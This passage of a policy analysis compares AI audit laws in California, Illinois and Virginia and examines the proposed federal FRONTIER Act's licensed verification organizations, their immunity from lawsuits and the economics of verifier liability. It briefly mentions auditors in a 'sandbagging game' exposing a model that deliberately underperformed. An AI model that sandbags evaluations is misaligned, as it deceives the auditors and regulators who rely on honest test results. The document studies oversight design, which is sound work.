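A group of academics and civil society experts supported the plan, arguing that AI changes too quickly for ordinary government agencies to regulate. They said that independent experts could devise strong safety standards while remaining accountable to officials, and that developers would gain legal clarity.

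The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the staff analysis for the legislature's first hearing on the plan, objected that the shield would reward companies for not looking closely for safety problems. In one of its examples, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts cars that use it on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer, because neither intended the death. The analysis also predicted that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards, as New York's car inspectors seem to have done.

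The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed sound safety standards, so a developer that met them could use that in its defense without any new law. The shield would therefore matter most when the certifier's standards were inadequate, which is when injured people most need the right to sue.

Business groups opposed the bill too, although it would have protected many of their members. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers and found terms such as "heightened care" too vague. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies instead. Both worried that the certifiers would leave out the industry's views.

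In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a *rebuttable presumption*. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. This protected developers much less, because a person suing for negligence normally has to produce such evidence anyway.

The presumption disappeared in the next major rewrite. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the January version, which would have set up a state commission on AI safety standards. By July, the bill gave the commission seven members and required it to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for safety. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. TechNet warned of conflicting rules in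 different states. The final law dropped the commission and both sets of standards, and left an existing agency to set criteria for auditors.

Only one sentence of the safe harbor remains. It says that in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A developer can cite a good audit in its defense, and an injured person can argue that the audit was superficial. This is close to how the Consumer Attorneys had described existing practice. It is somewhat unclear which audits qualify, because the agency no longer writes audit standards and only has to "identify and consider" existing ones when it sets its criteria.

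Dropping the safe harbor was probably right, since a certificate can't justify immunity while nobody agrees on what a good audit requires. But it removed the strongest incentive for developers to volunteer, though they may still want an IVO's approval to reassure customers or insurers.

### One developer under both laws

A hypothetical San Francisco developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and a safety framework that promises a biology test before every release. It is considering hiring a small firm that helped write the framework. An audit would show that staff skipped the test once and that the test is too easy. The table shows how this would work in 2029, once both states' rules apply.

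| Question | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year | No |
| Can it hire this firm? | Perhaps. The act does not expressly ban auditors from reviewing their own work | Not for a covered audit of that framework |
| What can the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
| Must the report mention the skipped test? | Yes, if the deviation is material | Yes, if it falls within the audit's scope |
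| Must it mention that the test is too easy? | No | No, though a developer could ask an IVO to assess this |
| Who receives the report? | The public and the state, with redactions | The developer |
| Who can discipline the auditor? | Nobody under the act | The agency, or the accountancy board for licensed accountants |

The two states disagree about whether audit requirements or rules for auditors should come first. In 2025, business groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The Assembly committee took their letter as a sign that California first needed rules on who may audit and by what standards. An early draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required annual audits, but the legislature removed that requirement. Illinois is starting with a mandate, in the hope that a guaranteed market will attract auditors and that standards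 will follow.

Illinois's audit mandate is the better starting point because auditors learn by auditing, and California's registry could list few frontier specialists if no developer hires them. But Illinois should adopt California's rules on independence. It could also require its auditors to register in California, but Illinois developers must start hiring auditors in January 2028, a year before California has to open its registry.

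The two laws might conflict. SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an auditor checking the same framework for Illinois might also be conducting a covered audit in California. California would then require the auditor to keep its evidence for 10 years, although Illinois lets the developer forbid the auditor to keep copies. A clause in AB 1405 that protects some audits required by earlier laws may prevent this conflict, but its wording is unclear.

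### Virginia's study and Carnegie's recommendations

Virginia is considering a stricter form of approval. HB 797, enacted in 2026, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. Unlike California's registry, a license could require auditors to prove their competence before starting work. Europe's shortage of medical-device certifiers shows the risk of setting strict requirements before enough auditors can meet them.

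*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, examines how California should carry out SB 53. Under that law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. It recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development.

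The report's contributors show how small that ecosystem is. One member of the writing group works at Transluce, another has joined Anthropic since finishing work on the report, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A cooling-off rule covering everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people best able to do the verification.

The Carnegie report also says that California faces an important choice about how detailed safety frameworks must be. This will affect Illinois, because a developer will probably use the same framework in both states. If California accepts a promise of "appropriate testing", an Illinois auditor will have almost nothing to check. If it requires a named test, a minimum number of testing hours and a score that blocks release, the auditor can check whether the developer did what it promised.

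## The FRONTIER Act and the liability of licensed verifiers

Congress could override the Illinois mandate, possibly before the first audits are due. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would require large AI developers nationwide to hire an auditor every year to check compliance, much as Illinois does. A few of the largest would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, which neither Illinois nor California requires. If a model caused a catastrophe, the IVO that assessed it would be immune from almost all lawsuits.

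Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. In early September it was still before two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). None of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill, and details of the July text may change.

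### Two audits that ask different questions

Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. The two audits would apply only to developers that also earn and spend above certain thresholds.

| | Compliance audit (section 4) | Adequacy assessment (section 5) |
|---|---|---|
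| Who must buy it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
| Who can do it | Any competent outsider with no financial ties to the developer | A licensed IVO |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
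| Timing | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the government, at the same time |
| Auditor's protection from lawsuits | None | Near-total for catastrophic harm |

About five companies would need an IVO, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (Parshall, 2026). The requirements apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and spending tests, so one that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, would need neither audit however much it spent. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, wants an IVO to be required if a developer meets either test. He also wants officials to be able to lower the computing threshold as training becomes more efficient, because the July text lets them only raise it.

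The compliance audit is stronger than the Illinois version. Auditors could question staff and examine computer systems, and a developer that skipped the audit could owe $1 million for each day of delay. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If those requirements were specific, a developer could no longer pass the audit by promising an easy test and running it.

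### What would happen to state laws

The bill grew out of a much longer June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Roll Call, 2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the ban, according to King.

The July bill would override fewer state laws, but it has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply general laws such as negligence to developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive. California's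 rules for auditors might survive, because the clause concerns duties placed on developers.

This clause has a serious timing flaw. It would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while the federal duties to follow a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor would start a year later. The IVO requirement would start a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client, so probably at least 18 months after enactment. If the bill passed in March 2027, California would apparently lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework rules a year before the federal ones began. According to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, AVERI otherwise praises the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Parshall points out that the ban on state laws could remain even if a court struck down the federal duties.

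OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including mandatory independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. A single federal law would also spare OpenAI from following several state versions. Business groups feared conflicting state rules under California's SB 813, and the federal bill would largely remove those conflicts. But the groups also doubted officials' expertise, and those doubts could apply equally to a new federal office.

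### Getting and losing a license

An applicant for an IVO license would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could approve the plan only if every part was adequate "to ensure" that the models it covers meet the bill's risk standard. No current test can ensure that, so the Under Secretary would have to interpret "to ensure" loosely or reject every application.

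Requiring independence from the whole industry is stricter than Illinois's ban on financial ties between auditor and client. A strict reading could exclude METR because of its ties to developers. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their funding.

The developer would still choose its IVO and presumably pay it. Section 4 forbids fees that depend on the result of a compliance audit, but section 5 has no rule on IVO fees. The Under Secretary could fill this gap by regulation, or Congress could fill it with one sentence.

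An IVO would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and a developer that refused it could owe $1 million a day. Security restrictions would have to be narrow, and the IVO would have to report important limits on its access. The bill does not mention permission to train the model, which the auditors in the sandbagging game needed to expose Cedar, so an IVO would have to argue that such training is "reasonably necessary" for its assessment.

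An IVO would also depend on employees being willing to talk. The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill does not. Under the bill, anyone could confidentially report a serious safety incident, so Americans for Responsible Innovation slightly overstates the problem when it objects, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. But the bill would not protect an employee who reported an incident from being fired.

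The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if the IVO misled the government, lost its independence, fell behind the technology or failed to follow its plan. The same would apply if models it had verified turned out not to meet the risk standard, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give IVOs a good reason to document the problems they find. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect their licenses, which would make the serious findings harder to spot.

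*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the Under Secretary's many duties, from writing the licensing rules to receiving incident reports. Parshall notes that the official would not need Senate confirmation or have a fixed term, and that the bill provides no money for the work. The June draft had given CAISI a role in supervising IVOs and authorized $100 million a year for it.

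### One adverse finding, day by day

Suppose an IVO reports in January that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are adequate. In March, new tests convince the IVO that a determined novice can get past them. If everyone used all the time allowed, the process would go like this:

1. **Day 0:** The IVO determines that its January finding is no longer valid.
2. **Day 7:** It sends a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The report describes the problem, recommends fixes and says whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe.
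3. **Day 14:** The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do.
4. **Day 21:** The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
5. **Day 28:** The developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary. This is 21 days after it received the report.

If the IVO decides that the model fails the risk standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must also refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, before the supplemental report is due. The Secretary could then suspend use of the model, including by the developer's own staff. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible.

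Sending the report directly to the government would improve on current practice. METR had to negotiate with OpenAI over the text of its Hugging Face report, whereas an IVO's client could not soften the findings before officials saw them. The public would see less than officials. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of the regular reports, but the bill does not require them to publish supplemental reports, so customers might not hear about the March finding until the next regular report.

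The deadlines are also looser than they look, because each one runs from the day the IVO decides, not from the day it first sees evidence. An IVO afraid of upsetting its client could put off deciding by asking for more tests.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". It already defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so a literal reader could call almost any such risk "present". One IVO might therefore refer every serious weakness to the Secretary, while another might wait until an attack was under way.

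Without an emergency order, the bill would not clearly force a developer to follow an IVO's recommendations. Fathom, which champions licensed verifiers, therefore wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps earlier. The Secretary would not have to act on a referral either, as Parshall notes. In the example, the developer could reply on time that it disagreed with the IVO and keep selling the model while officials considered what to do.

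### Can an auditor verify that benefits outweigh risks?

IVOs would assess developers against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed to the incident in one of several ways, such as by helping to make a weapon.

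One way to apply this standard is to treat the risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits, B, exceed the probability of a catastrophe, p, multiplied by its cost, L (B > p × L). If a model has expected benefits of $20 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the limit is a 2% chance of catastrophe per year. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the limit falls to 0.2%.

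An auditor can't measure p nearly that precisely. Three hundred failed attempts to get a weapons answer can support an upper bound on how often the model gives one, but p also depends on how many people would try to build a weapon and how many could manage the remaining steps. A realistic estimate might range from 0.1% to 5%, and the model would pass at the low end and fail at the high end.

The benefits are just as uncertain, and the developer would supply many of the figures. The bill also does not say whether to measure a model's benefits against having no model or against the next best model. If a rival's model could provide $19 billion of the $20 billion in benefits, the new model adds $1 billion. Counting only that $1 billion would lower the acceptable risk from 2% to 0.1%.

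Even with perfect figures, a developer could meet the standard while leaving out a cheap safeguard. Suppose the $20 billion model has a 1% chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Another safeguard costing $100 million might halve that chance and prevent $5 billion in expected losses, but the standard doesn't require it. American courts often judge negligence by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. That test would be better for AI, because an IVO could apply it to one safeguard at a time without estimating the model's total benefits.

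Fathom praises the bill for holding developers and verifiers to one public standard. But two competent IVOs could apply that standard to the same model and reach opposite conclusions. The Under Secretary could make this less likely by using the power to set minimum requirements for assessments. These could specify, for example, which attackers to consider, how much effort to put into elicitation and which results count as a failure. An accountable official would then decide how much risk to accept, and the IVO would decide whether the evidence showed that the model was within that limit.

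### Licensed verifiers that compete

In April 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. As King describes the idea, the government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways to achieve them. The main advantage is that methods could improve without a new law. An IVO that learned to detect sandbagging in a week instead of a month could charge less and win clients, and its rivals would have to catch up.

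King expects reputation to discipline the market because no developer would want an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. IVOs would also know that the government could take away their licenses for biased or shoddy work.

Because the developer chooses the IVO, IVOs compete to offer what developers want. Developers may want speed and low prices, but some will also want an IVO that finds very little. King's argument about reputation doesn't rule out an IVO that is fast, cheap and lenient. Competition seems to have made New York's car inspectors more lenient even though the state could revoke their licenses.

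The bill gives the Under Secretary one good tool against leniency, the power to order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. If officials ordered these assessments at random and used a different IVO, they would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the bill does not require random checks, and an office without a budget would struggle to run them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent. These reports would help Congress notice a problem, but not necessarily in time to stop a bad assessment.

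There may also be too little competition. The IVO requirement would start after just one IVO with room for a client had a license, so about five companies might have to share a single verifier. That verifier would have less reason to be lenient, but the government would find it hard to revoke its license.

### What the immunity covers

Section 5(q) protects a licensed IVO against "all claims for loss" from a catastrophic risk of a model it has assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. Unlike the shield that California dropped, this protection does not extend to the developer.

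Injured people would find the exception hard to use. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. An IVO that followed the bill and the government's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other products for public health emergencies. To meet it, the IVO must have intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk whose harm was very likely to outweigh any benefit. Negligence and recklessness are not enough. The 2005 law also created a fund to compensate people injured by those products, but the FRONTIER Act has no such fund for people harmed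 by AI.

An IVO that asked a model ten easy biology questions and declared the model's safeguards adequate would probably be immune, because it might have been careless or even reckless but would not have intended any wrong. If the IVO hid a failed test to keep a client, people injured in a resulting attack might be able to sue, but a company that lost a $2 billion factory in the same attack could not, because the exception does not cover property damage.

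The wording has some odd effects. An IVO could apparently still face an ordinary negligence claim if a model injured 30 people and did little other damage, but not if the model injured 3,000. The immunity also seems to prevent a developer from suing its own IVO for a careless assessment that led to a catastrophe. It is unclear whether a specialist subcontractor would share the protection. Under the bill, a subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the IVO, but only licensed IVOs receive immunity. A small biosecurity lab might therefore be liable for work it did for a large, immune accounting firm.

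### Why liability may not make a verifier careful

To see what the immunity might cost, suppose an assessed model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and an IVO could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $1 million on extra checking. The checking would be worthwhile for society because it would reduce the expected loss by 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million.

If the IVO were fully liable but had only $50 million in assets, it could not lose more than $50 million. The extra checking would save it 0.005 × $50 million, or $250,000, so it would lose money by doing that checking. This is the *limited-assets problem*.

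| Who pays if the catastrophe happens | Expected saving from the extra checking | Worth $1 million to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $5 million | Yes |
| A fully liable IVO with $50 million | $250,000 | No |
| A fully liable IVO with $200 million | $1 million | It breaks even |
| An immune IVO | $0 | No |

In this example, immunity doesn't change what the small IVO does, because liability wouldn't have made it careful. Immunity matters more for a large accounting or testing firm with over $200 million to lose, because liability would have given it a reason to do the extra checking. That incentive shrinks if a court makes the IVO pay only its share of the damage. An IVO with unlimited assets that expected to bear 10% of the loss would save only $500,000 by doing the extra checking.

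The developer's liability could fill part of the gap. A developer large enough to need an IVO could probably survive a $1 billion judgment, so it would want the extra checking if it expected to pay for the whole loss. But victims might not be able to trace an attack to the developer's model, especially if someone had stolen a copy. A developer might also prefer an easy assessment that it could cite in its defense.

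### Whether losing a license can replace liability

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill removes most of their legal liability, so accountability would have to come from the threat of losing their license.

Suppose the license will bring the IVO $30 million in future profits, and the government would certainly revoke it after a catastrophe. The extra checking then saves the immune IVO an average of 0.005 × $30 million, or $150,000, far less than it costs. Catastrophes would also be too rare to reveal which IVOs are careless. If each of five companies had a 1% annual chance of causing one, the first would take about 20 years on average.

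Even a catastrophe might not settle whether the IVO had done a bad job. The bill's standard accepts some risk, so a model could meet it and still cause a disaster. An IVO threatened with revocation could argue that its estimate had been reasonable and the disaster had been bad luck.

The license works much better as an incentive if the government can catch careless work before anything goes wrong. If officials had a 4% chance of discovering that the IVO had skipped the $1 million of checking, and always revoked its license when they did, skipping it would cost the IVO $1.2 million on average, more than it would save. Officials could look for missing tests and unsupported conclusions, much as the PCAOB's inspectors do, though they might still miss weak elicitation.

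This solution works only if the regulator has enough money to inspect IVOs and there are enough licensed IVOs to make the threat of revoking a license believable. The July bill guarantees neither, so random inspections should be a condition of the immunity.

### Insurance and the case for some protection

A good practical argument for limiting the liability of IVOs is that full insurance might be too expensive or unavailable. In the example, insuring the full $1 billion loss would cost at least $10 million, not counting the cost of the extra checking, because the insurer would face a 1% chance of paying it all. That is more than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues expect a high-assurance audit to cost. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes to estimate that chance from, so they might charge far more or refuse coverage.

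Unlimited liability could also attract the wrong firms. A wealthy company with an established reputation might stay out because one mistake could ruin it, while a new firm with few assets would have little to lose. TÜV Rheinland's years in the French courts would give any established certifier a reason to hesitate. Since nobody has settled what a careful AI assessment involves, an IVO would also struggle to predict what a court would consider negligent.

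These are reasons to limit liability, but they don't justify protecting reckless IVOs or excluding all property damage. Congress could make IVOs liable for recklessness and fraud up to a cap, and require them to carry insurance for that amount. With a $200 million cap in the example, the expected payout would be $2 million without the extra checking and $1 million with it. An insurer that could tell whether the IVO did the extra checking could lower the premium enough to pay for it. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the IVO's work, which would help an underfunded regulator.

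Insurance against recklessness might cost less, since fewer claims would succeed, but insurers might refuse to cover deliberate fraud, or this kind of risk at all. If so, developers could pay into a common fund for victims, with the government covering losses beyond it. US nuclear plant operators already have a similar arrangement, in which each buys private insurance and all contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. A fund would compensate victims even when nobody could prove that an IVO had been reckless, but it would make IVOs more careful only if those found at fault had to repay part of the money.
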